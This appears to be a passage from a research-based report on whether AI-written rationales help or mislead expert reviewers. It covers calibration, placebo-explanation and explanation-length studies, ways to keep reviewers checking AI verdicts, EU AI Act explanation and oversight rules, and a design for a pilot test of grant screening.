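A persuader who wants the investment then argues that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three startups matter. That makes the estimate:

$$\frac{3+1}{3+2}=80\%$$

The investor has learned no new facts about the startups. In the example, the chance of success never changed, so 57% is the right estimate. But the false story, that the chance changed after the second startup, fits the record better. Two failures followed by three successes had a probability of 8.3% under that story, compared with 1.7% if the chance stayed the same. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt the story they have heard that makes the known facts most likely, so the investor believes the persuader.

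The investor mistakenly ignores that the persuader chose the story after seeing the record. She could instead consider every point at which the chance might have changed. If she gives a 50% probability to no change and splits the rest equally among the four gaps between startups, her estimate is about 70%. The record contains some evidence of a change, but less than the persuader's story suggests.

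A reviewer reading a narrative rationale can make the same mistake. The well-sensor proposal has a laboratory prototype and a partner "to be confirmed". A language model can turn these facts into a story about either a team that isn't ready or a promising team at an early stage. Both stories may fit the proposal well, so a good fit is little evidence that the verdict is right.

In the theory, persuaders also face a limit, because a story that makes the facts unsurprising can't also make them a reason for a large change of mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a basketball player who makes a single free throw. Nobody could use that shot to persuade a fan that the player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time.

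Reinterpretation can help people too. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's *Online Appendix* divides the effect of persuasion into two components. The information component is what the person gains by replacing their own interpretation of the facts with the true one. The framing component is the further gain or loss from adopting the persuader's interpretation instead of the true one. A rationale can therefore help a real reader even when it only reworks information the reader already has, as it does in Guo and colleagues' proof.

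The theory leaves out some defences that real readers have. Its investor can't invent a story of her own, and in the basic version she doesn't discount the persuader's story even though the persuader wants her money. An experienced reviewer reading an AI's rationale can come up with her own explanation and can discount the AI's because of its source. Whether she does so with 200 proposals to read is an empirical question.

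### Measuring the change in confidence

To measure what a rationale adds, researchers need verdicts already known to be right or wrong. They show each verdict to some people with the rationale and to others without it, and ask how likely the AI is to be right. (Asking people how confident they are in their own decision is different, since someone who has just overridden the AI may be very confident.) Here are some invented results:

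| Average confidence in the advice | Without rationale | With rationale | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the advice is right | 70% | 82% | +12 points |
| When the advice is wrong | 60% | 71% | +11 points |
| Difference | 10 points | 11 points | +1 point |

The last figure is a difference in differences. With rationales, confidence rose by 12 points when the advice was right and by 11 points when it was wrong, so discrimination improved by only one point. If researchers had tested only right advice, they might have credited the rationales with a 12-point improvement.

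Whether the general rise is harmful depends on how confident people were without rationales. A simple check is the calibration gap, which is average confidence in the advice minus the share of advice that was right. If the AI is right 80% of the time, average confidence with rationales is 0.8 × 82 + 0.2 × 71 = 79.8%, so the gap is −0.2 points. Without rationales it was −12 points, so people had undervalued the advice, and the rationales almost eliminated the gap.

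The same change would be harmful with an AI that is right only 60% of the time. People were already 6 points too confident in it, and the rationales would make them almost 18 points too confident.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of the individual probabilities. It takes the difference between each stated probability and what happened, squares it, and averages the results:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

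Here, *p* is the person's confidence that the advice is right, and *o* is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. If everyone in the example gives exactly the average answer, the results are:

| | AI right 80%, no rationale | AI right 80%, rationale | AI right 60%, no rationale | AI right 60%, rationale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
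| Average confidence | 68.0% | 79.8% | 66.0% | 77.6% |
| Calibration gap | −12.0 points | −0.2 | +6.0 | +17.6 |
| Brier score | 0.144 | 0.127 | 0.198 | 0.221 |

The rationales improve the Brier score for the better AI and worsen it for the weaker one, though they affect discrimination equally for both. An organisation with the better AI might welcome the rise in confidence, but that rise doesn't show that people are responding to the quality of the reasons. A sentence about the system's track record might have had the same effect. If the AI got worse, people would get little warning from these rationales.

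The calibration gap can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a reviewer says she is 90% confident in each of 100 AI verdicts, of which 80 are right, and 60% confident in each of another 100, of which 70 are right. Her average confidence and the AI's accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, even though she was 10 points too confident about the first group and 10 points too doubtful about the second. Expected calibration error is the average size of the error in each group, regardless of direction, weighted by the number of judgments in the group. In this example it is 10 points.

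A difference in differences is also hard to measure precisely. If confidence ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, it takes about 500 independent ratings in each of the four cells to have a good chance of detecting a 5-point gain in discrimination. Detecting a 1-point gain would take over 12,000 per cell. An experiment can therefore be large enough to detect a clear general rise in confidence but far too small to detect whether discrimination improved.

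### Empty explanations

Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation by giving some people a placebo explanation, one with no useful information, such as "The proposal failed because it did not meet the standard for passing." If these people become just as confident as those given a real explanation, the content of the real one probably didn't cause the increase in confidence.

The idea of placebo explanations comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to comply with a request when it came with a reason, even a trivial one. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested such explanations in a lesson about when Americans should start claiming Social Security, the state pension. They divided 189 people recruited online into three equal groups. Everyone chose claiming ages in ten practice scenarios and saw the best answers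 afterwards. One group also got explanations of the rules behind those answers, one got placebo explanations that contained no new information, and one got no explanations. Everyone then completed ten more scenarios without help, for a bonus that depended on accuracy.

People rated the real and empty explanations as equally satisfying, but those who got the real ones made smaller errors on the test (p = 0.0025) and earned larger bonuses. Those who got empty explanations did not do significantly better than those who got none. Satisfaction ratings therefore didn't indicate whether an explanation had taught people anything. However, the experiment doesn't show whether empty explanations make people believe wrong advice, since the answers that came with them were always right.

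Experiments on how meaningless explanations affect trust in advice have had mixed results. Shymanski and colleagues describe one by Eiband and others in which a system recommended healthy choices, and real and placebo explanations raised trust equally. In another, by Pias and others, placebo explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. But Liu found that placebo explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them, and Nourani and others found that meaningful heatmaps affected people's confidence differently from meaningless ones.

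Even real explanations don't always increase trust. They did in *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), where every format raised scores on a trust questionnaire. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), however, people trusted a system less with full explanations than with none, possibly because the explanations were too long or complex. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared faithful explanations with random ones. Neither increased self-reported trust, and both reduced it for the most accurate classifier. People distrusted a classifier that was almost always wrong, whatever explanation came with it. They may have needed no explanation to see that it was bad, but a bad AI is harder to recognize when it is screening proposals.

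An organisation therefore can't assume that just any text will make people more confident. To find out, it has to test its own rationales against a placebo. One placebo is an empty rationale, which tests whether having a reason is enough to raise confidence. Another is a fluent, detailed rationale written for a different proposal. Anyone who compares it with the proposal should notice that it doesn't fit, so if confidence still rises, people probably aren't making the comparison.

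In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used this second kind of placebo, but tested it on the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rather than on people. The models estimated how far off a forecast of household electricity use was. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one, and 3.90 with one written for a different week. Accuracy did not differ detectably. The researchers conclude that adding text raises confidence, whatever the text contains, although the increase from the mismatched explanations fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). These results are not evidence about how people respond, but the design would be worth repeating with human reviewers.

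### Longer explanations

Another approach is to keep the answer the same and vary how the AI presents it. Marusich and colleagues did this with persuasive language. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the length of the explanation and how certain it sounded.

The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, either multiple-choice on academic subjects or short trivia, with a language model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

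The researchers measured how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which confidence was higher for the right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. With ordinary explanations, people scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models' internal confidence therefore contained information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but people couldn't recover much of it from the explanations.

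In the second part of the study, the explanations came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34. The shortest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" or a less certain equivalent.

People were more confident with short explanations than with no reasons, and more confident still with long ones. The extra words raised their confidence in right and wrong answers alike, but did not help them tell the two apart. The average AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasons, and the data were about four times more likely if there was no real difference than if there was one.

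A long explanation also contains more claims than a short one, so the experiment varied more than length. But these readers got nothing useful from the extra claims. Most lacked specialist knowledge, and when they rejected the model's answer on a multiple-choice question, they were right only 33% of the time. An expert might have been able to check the claims. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking on health questions, cites earlier findings that plausible advice is especially likely to make people trust wrong information when they lack prior knowledge. Still, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not detectably better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than those who rated it lower.

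On multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated how often the models were right, with an expected calibration error of about 29 points for GPT-3.5. Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions, as in Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% of the set. This choice doesn't affect the results on length, because the researchers showed the same questions with explanations of every length.

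Steyvers and colleagues found that people were much more confident when the explanation began "I am sure" than when it began "I am not sure". This difference was unwarranted in the experiment, because each question appeared about equally often with each wording, so the wording did not indicate whether the answer was right. They then reanalysed only the responses where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, people's calibration and discrimination were both better. A phrase like "I am sure" is therefore useful only if the system uses it more often when it is right.

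In the matched subset, people could tell more easily when GPT-3.5 or PaLM2 was likely to be wrong, but their own answers didn't improve because they didn't know enough to correct the model's. An expert reviewer has more to gain from the same warning, being more likely to know the right answer.

Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may be why the models' ordinary explanations sound too sure. Developers often ask people to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind those people prefer. People tend to prefer long, detailed explanations, so this may teach the model to write them even when it has little basis for its answer. If so, length would be a particularly poor sign that an answer is right.

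### Reasons for right and wrong verdicts

Researchers can test whether reasons strengthen belief in wrong advice by having a language model argue for both the right and the wrong answer. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) did this with news headlines in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. For each headline, GPT-3 completed the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because...", so one explanation supported the right label and the other supported the wrong one. The researchers call explanations for the wrong label "deceptive", although GPT-3 was only continuing a sentence. The final set had 28 headlines, each with both explanations. The two kinds did not differ significantly in length, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so people couldn't rely on those cues to spot the wrong ones.

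The experiment's 589 participants rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's response, and could then revise their ratings. Some saw only labels, and others also saw explanations. Wrong labels alone changed people's beliefs. Danry and colleagues report that adding explanations to them raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

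Their title makes a different claim, that deceptive explanations changed beliefs more than honest ones did. The changes were larger, but that doesn't show that the deceptive explanations were better arguments. Someone who rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but down by three after a deceptive one. If people already leaned towards the right answer, wrong advice could move their ratings further. The comparison between explained and unexplained wrong labels avoids this problem.

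The researchers also checked whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the label would have to be right if the explanation was true. For example, "The bridge is closed, because bridges need regular repairs" is invalid, because this bridge could be open even if bridges need regular repairs. People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. Danry and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the bad logic.

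The results for true headlines raise a doubt about this. The deceptive explanation argued that these headlines were false, so people who noticed its bad logic should have believed them more. Instead, belief was 0.31 points lower with invalid explanations, though this difference was not significant. Perhaps a badly argued explanation makes a headline seem dubious whichever side it supports.

An explanation can also be logical but factually wrong. "The team has no prototype, so it fails criterion 2" is a valid argument even if the team has three prototypes. A reviewer who accepts the logic still has to check the claim about the prototype against the proposal.

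When given deceptive explanations, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines slightly more than other people did. A standard test of reflective thinking did not identify people who could resist the explanations. The experiment used lay people and an old model, and self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of expertise, so the results can't show how a specialist would respond to a newer system. But they are a reason not to rely on reviewers' own sense of whether they know enough to judge an AI's reasons.

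### Feeling that one understands

People often think they understand how something works until they have to explain it. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. For instance, someone may feel that they understand a bicycle and then find they can't draw where the chain goes.

Explanations of an AI's individual decisions can make people feel that they understand the system, even when the explanations are not enough to understand it. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Chromik and others that found this effect, especially among people without domain expertise. When participants had to answer questions that tested their understanding, their ratings of it fell.

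Suppose a reviewer reads that the well-sensor budget "omits the cost of replacing sensors after the first year" and feels she understands why the proposal failed. She may not know how long such sensors last, or whether the AI would have passed the proposal if the budget had included that cost. Researchers could ask her one of these questions before she states her confidence. If the question alone lowers her confidence equally in right and wrong verdicts, then either the presentation produced some of the confidence she reported without the question, or the question made her too cautious. The calibration gap would show which is more likely.

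### Why trust ratings are misleading

Many researchers ask people how much they trust an AI system and treat a higher rating as a sign that the explanations work. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration that this can mislead. Participants saw photographs of meals and decided whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time gave advice with two kinds of explanation. One listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, and the other showed four similar meals with known fat content.

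People trusted and preferred the AI when it listed ingredients, but they were better at recognising the AI's errors when it showed similar meals. A designer who chose the explanation with the higher trust rating would have picked the one that helped people notice fewer mistakes.

The ratings also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, participants already knew the fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. They trusted and preferred the explanations that showed similar meals. This task required them to study the explanations, whereas people making their own decisions could choose how much attention to pay. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that neither trust ratings nor success at predicting an AI's output can safely replace measuring people's decisions.

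In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when misleading explanations hid its bias as when better, truthful ones revealed it.

*Trust Me on This* (2026) asks about trust in particular answers, which avoids one weakness of a general trust rating. Participants compared two AI-generated answers to the same question, one of them objectively better, and the researchers measured how explanations changed which one they trusted. Participants did not always choose the better answer. Citing sources increased trust the most, but only for factual or technical questions.

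A single trust rating given at the end of an experiment covers the whole system, so it can't measure whether participants trusted the right verdicts more than the wrong ones. To measure that difference, researchers have to ask about individual verdicts, including some that are wrong, and compare the answers with whether each verdict was correct.

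## Choosing a form of advice that keeps experts checking

An organisation choosing a form of advice needs to know which errors each form produces and what those errors cost. Suppose the foundation screens the same 100 proposals with two forms, with these invented results:

| | Bare recommendation | Narrative rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals rejected (false negatives) | 8 | 14 |
| Weak proposals advanced (false positives) | 20 | 12 |
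| Total errors | 28 | 26 |

Narrative advice produces two fewer errors, so it is the better choice if all errors cost the same. Now let a false positive cost 1 unit and a false negative cost *c*. Narrative advice is worse when:

$$14c+12 > 8c+20 \quad\Rightarrow\quad c > \tfrac{8}{6}\approx 1.33$$

Suppose a weak proposal that advances wastes three hours of a second-round reviewer's time. The foundation should then prefer unexplained advice if it would spend more than four hours to save one good proposal, as most funders probably would. A bank might reasonably choose explained advice, because a bad loan usually costs it more than a lost customer.

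The foundation should choose *c* before it sees any results, or it will be tempted to pick a ratio that favours the interface it already likes. Fewer false positives alone are not a reason to add narratives, because the foundation could also make screening stricter by raising the AI's cutoff or telling reviewers to reject more.

There are also alternatives to both of these forms.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

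The simplest alternative is to change only the order, so that the reviewer reads the proposal and records "pass" or "fail" before she sees the AI's verdict. A wrong "fail" from the AI can't influence her first reading, and if they disagree, she already has her own opinion to compare with the AI's.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 as one of three "cognitive forcing" measures, which put an obstacle between people and the advice. The other two made people wait for the advice or ask for it. According to Miller, these measures slightly reduced over-reliance compared with explanations, but performance did not differ significantly. Participants also liked the measures least. The experiment involved lay people and predates advice written by language models, so it is now mainly of historical interest. In the more recent experiment on rashes, physicians' final accuracy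 didn't depend detectably on whether they or the AI went first.

The cost is that the reviewer has to do the whole job before the AI contributes anything. She can recover some of that time by looking again only at disagreements. Suppose she is right on 70% of 200 proposals, the AI is right on 75%, and their errors are independent:

| | Proposals | Who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer and AI agree | 120 | Both on 105, neither on 15 |
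| Reviewer and AI disagree | 80 | AI on 45, reviewer on 35 |

The reviewer and the AI are right on 87.5% of the 120 proposals they agree on, so she can leave those alone and spend her remaining time on the other 80. If false negatives are very harmful, the foundation could advance every proposal that either of them would pass. But nobody looks again at the 15 cases where both are wrong, and there will be more of these if they tend to make the same mistakes.

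Slowing experts down may also make their decisions less accurate. Miller warns that methods designed to override intuition can waste expertise, and cites a gastroenterology study in which intuitive diagnoses were more accurate than those reached by systematically testing hypotheses. Having experts decide before they see the AI's advice avoids most of this problem, because they can still record a quick judgment.

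### Reasons for and against, with or without a verdict

Miller would go further and drop the verdict. In his "evaluative AI", the system helps people narrow down their options, and they choose which ones to examine. For each, it presents the evidence for and against. A reviewer inclined to fund the well sensors would see that the team has a working prototype and the support of the district water board, but no field test and an incomplete budget. She could then ask about another option, such as a smaller grant for a field trial.

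Miller bases this on research into how experts make decisions. They tend to arrive at a few likely options by intuition and then look for evidence about each. Good decision-makers look for evidence against an option as well as for it. With an explained recommendation, experts instead have to work out why the AI reached its verdict.

In his paper, Miller argues for this design but doesn't test it. He reports that at one of his talks, all but three of more than 100 people preferred this kind of adviser. Their preference is weak evidence that it would improve their decisions, since people liked cognitive forcing least even though it reduced over-reliance. Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and time to explore. It would therefore suit the final choice among 20 proposals better than a first screen of 2,200.

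Advice can still be slanted when the system leaves out the verdict. If a language model lists five weaknesses and one strength, most reviewers will infer a negative verdict.

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested something close to two-sided reasons. They recruited 208 people online to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. Everyone saw a language model's verdict on each claim, with the model's certainty as a percentage, and could open two evidence documents. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

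One group got no further explanation. Another read an explanation that argued for the verdict. A third read an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which listed the passages that raised or lowered its certainty.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for and against certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
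| Gap in points | 37.3 | 36.6 | 39.3 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

The groups did not differ significantly in their use of the verdicts. Each group made only about 276 decisions on wrong verdicts, so the difference between any two groups has a margin of error of about 8 points. Two-sided reasons may help a little, but this experiment was too small to detect a small benefit.

They might also have done better if the AI had given better reasons. One claim was that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The AI cited a headline debunking a version of this claim as evidence against it, then cited a fragment of the same headline as evidence for it.

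The difference in how many people opened all the evidence was significant. Explanations replaced some of the checking, as they seem to have done for the ward managers, but did not detectably make people accept more wrong verdicts. Warren and colleagues suggest that people can more easily notice when the AI has misread the evidence if its explanations refer closely to that evidence.

Even with explanations, more than half of the participants opened everything, and only three of the 208 opened nothing. In the earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, where the evidence was behind external links, people clicked only 10–28% of the time. A designer who wants reviewers to check "reports no field test" should therefore put the relevant page of the proposal next to the claim. Checking doesn't have to take long, since sessions averaged 30 minutes, including instructions and questionnaires,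 and people spent less than four minutes on each claim on average.

The wording of the question may also matter. In early trial sessions, Warren and colleagues asked people whether each claim was true. People often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers instead asked whether people would use the AI's verdict. There were only a handful of these sessions, but a foundation that wants independent judgment should probably ask "Does this proposal meet the criteria?" rather than "Do you accept this recommendation?"

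The experiment doesn't test Miller's idea of withholding a verdict, because everyone in it saw one. The closest evidence is still the ambiguous result from *To Believe or Not To Believe* on passages without a recommendation.

### Making reviewers write their own reasons

Another option is to keep the AI's verdict but require the expert to write down a reason for accepting or rejecting it. This makes them at least think about the advice, and they may notice that they have no good reason to accept it.

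*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) tested this in a university data science course. Students wrote a short research proposal and got eight suggestions for improving it from GPT-4.1, four of which the researchers had designed to be bad. One bad suggestion cited a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and the other three recommended an irrelevant data source, a faulty interpretation of possible results, and an unsuitable structure. In the main comparison, 65 students accepted or rejected each suggestion with a click, and another 64 also had to briefly justify each decision in writing.

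| | Click only | Click and justify |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Gap in points | 16 | 45 |

The fall for flawed suggestions was statistically significant, and the small rise for sound ones was not. The students became much better at telling good suggestions from bad, an improvement that most explanations in earlier experiments did not produce.

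Extra clicks alone don't seem to have helped. About 31% of the students who had to click on each suggestion accepted all eight, compared with 32% of another group who could accept everything at once. The figure was 16% among students who had to give justifications.

Writing justifications added about 22 seconds per suggestion among students who rejected at least one. Their median time for all eight decisions was 297 seconds with justifications and 121 without. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong. Half of the suggestions in the experiment were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce. If one in ten was flawed, the 24-point fall would prevent about 2.4 mistakes per 100 suggestions and require about 37 minutes of writing. That is about 15 minutes per mistake prevented, which is worth spending if the mistake is rejecting a good proposal.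 Justifying a verdict on a whole proposal would probably take longer, though.

The justifications were often shallow. Students accepted bad suggestions with comments such as "worth adding", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same three words. Of those who rejected the fabricated theory, only 14 mentioned a factual problem with it. Another 18 objected only that it was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it, so they might have accepted a fabricated theory that supported their argument.

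It is also unclear why the requirement worked. It may have helped because writing takes time, or because a request for reasons hints that some suggestions are bad. Tao and colleagues point out that general suspicion should have reduced acceptance of the sound suggestions too, and it didn't. They think the requirement mostly helps people who already know enough to spot the flaw. If so, it should work better for experts than for students, but the experiment included no experts and didn't measure what each student knew.

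Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions may work badly when the AI's advice includes a narrative rationale. When students accepted the unsuitable structure, they often just repeated the promised benefits from the AI's advice. A reviewer who sees a 200-word rationale could do the same. The foundation could hide the rationale until she has written her own reason, or require her to point to a specific passage in the proposal.

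If reviewers have to write a justification only when they override the AI, agreeing takes less effort than disagreeing. A foundation that worries most about false negatives should ask for a reason for every rejection, including those that match the AI's verdict.

### Reasons for the applicant and reasons for the reviewer

One objection to judging advice only by its accuracy is that people may have a right to know why an institution turned them down, even if giving reasons doesn't reduce errors. BEUC, an umbrella group for European consumer organisations, makes this case in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), arguing that people who don't know why a decision went against them can't challenge it when it is unfair or wrong.

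This is a good argument for giving the applicant reasons, but it doesn't show that the reviewer should read an AI's rationale before deciding. She could decide first, write down her own reasons, and send those to the applicant.

European law treats the two separately. *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, lets a person ask the organisation that made a decision for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment, but only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected grant for well sensors probably wouldn't qualify.

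*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. The article doesn't require written reasons for each case, so an organisation could try to meet it with highlighting, probabilities or training. A rationale that makes reviewers stop checking would work against the article's purpose.

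The two articles also have different dates, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed in July:

| | What the law requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, Annex III systems | Effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 14, AI in regulated products (Annex I) | Effective human oversight | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 86, most Annex III systems | Explanation to the person affected, on request | 2 August 2026 |

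The date for Article 86 comes from a consumer manual by Austria's Sozialministerium (2025), and the 2026 regulation postponed other parts of the Act without mentioning that article. The right may have little practical force yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply to Annex III until December 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by then will fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

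American credit rules also concern what the person affected is told. Infobae reports that in 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reminded lenders that the law requires them to give borrowers "specific" and "accurate" reasons when they use AI to help refuse credit. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and doesn't prescribe what a loan officer must see on the screen. The rules may have changed since then, so lenders should check the current text of Regulation B, which implements the Act.

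The word "accurate" creates a difficulty for bare advice. If a loan officer sees only "Refuse" and clicks "Agree", the true reason for the refusal is whatever drove the model's output. A language model could write a plausible letter justifying the refusal afterwards, but the letter might not give that reason. The lender therefore needs either a reliable way to extract the model's reasons or an officer who has reasons of her own. The same problem arises when the system uses data that the reviewer can't see, because she can't form her own view of it. In such cases the organisation has to show her the reasons, but it can wait until she has recorded her first decision.

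### Testing the options on real reviewers

None of these experiments show how the foundation's own reviewers would respond, but it could run a pilot test to find out. It should use past proposals, so that no applicant suffers, and ask a panel to judge each one carefully without AI. Some should be proposals that the foundation rejected, because otherwise it couldn't find its false negatives.

The foundation then runs its AI system on a large set of these proposals and selects a sample that includes many wrong verdicts of both kinds. Real mistakes are better than deliberately reversed verdicts, because the flaws in the rationale for a reversed verdict may be unusually easy or hard to spot. Reviewers should know that some verdicts are wrong, but not which ones or how many.

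Each reviewer works through one randomly drawn batch of proposals for each form of advice, with the batches in random order. The forms might be no advice, bare recommendations, narratives, and bare recommendations with a required justification. A batch with rationales written for other proposals would also show how much of the effect comes from presentation. Workload, time limits and pay should match those in normal screening, since reviewers with extra time for a pilot may check more than they usually would.

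The foundation needs about 170 decisions on wrong "fail" verdicts for each form of advice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in productive overrides from 60% to 45%. It needs more if some reviewers are much more sceptical than others. The decisions should cover at least a few dozen different mistakes, so that a handful of unusually persuasive rationales can't determine the result.

The results should show separately what reviewers did with each kind of verdict. The invented numbers at the start of this section could have come from this pattern, after adjusting for how often the AI makes each mistake in normal use:

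| AI's verdict | Per 100 proposals | Error if the reviewer... | Errors, bare | Errors, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong "fail" | 15 | follows it (false negative) | 6 | 12 |
| Right "pass" | 25 | overrides it (false negative) | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong "pass" | 10 | follows it (false positive) | 8 | 8 |
| Right "fail" | 50 | overrides it (false positive) | 12 | 4 |

Here, narratives change only how reviewers respond to "fail" verdicts. Reviewers accept more of these verdicts, both right and wrong, and override 3 in 15 wrong rejections, down from 9 in 15.

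If the foundation accepted every AI verdict, it would make 15 false negatives and 10 false positives. That total of 25 errors is lower than reviewers reach with either form of advice. Accepting every verdict is the best option when a false negative is less than about 1.43 times as bad as a false positive, and bare advice is best above that ratio. Narrative advice is never the best option. It beats bare advice only when false negatives matter so little, relative to false positives, that accepting every verdict would be better still.
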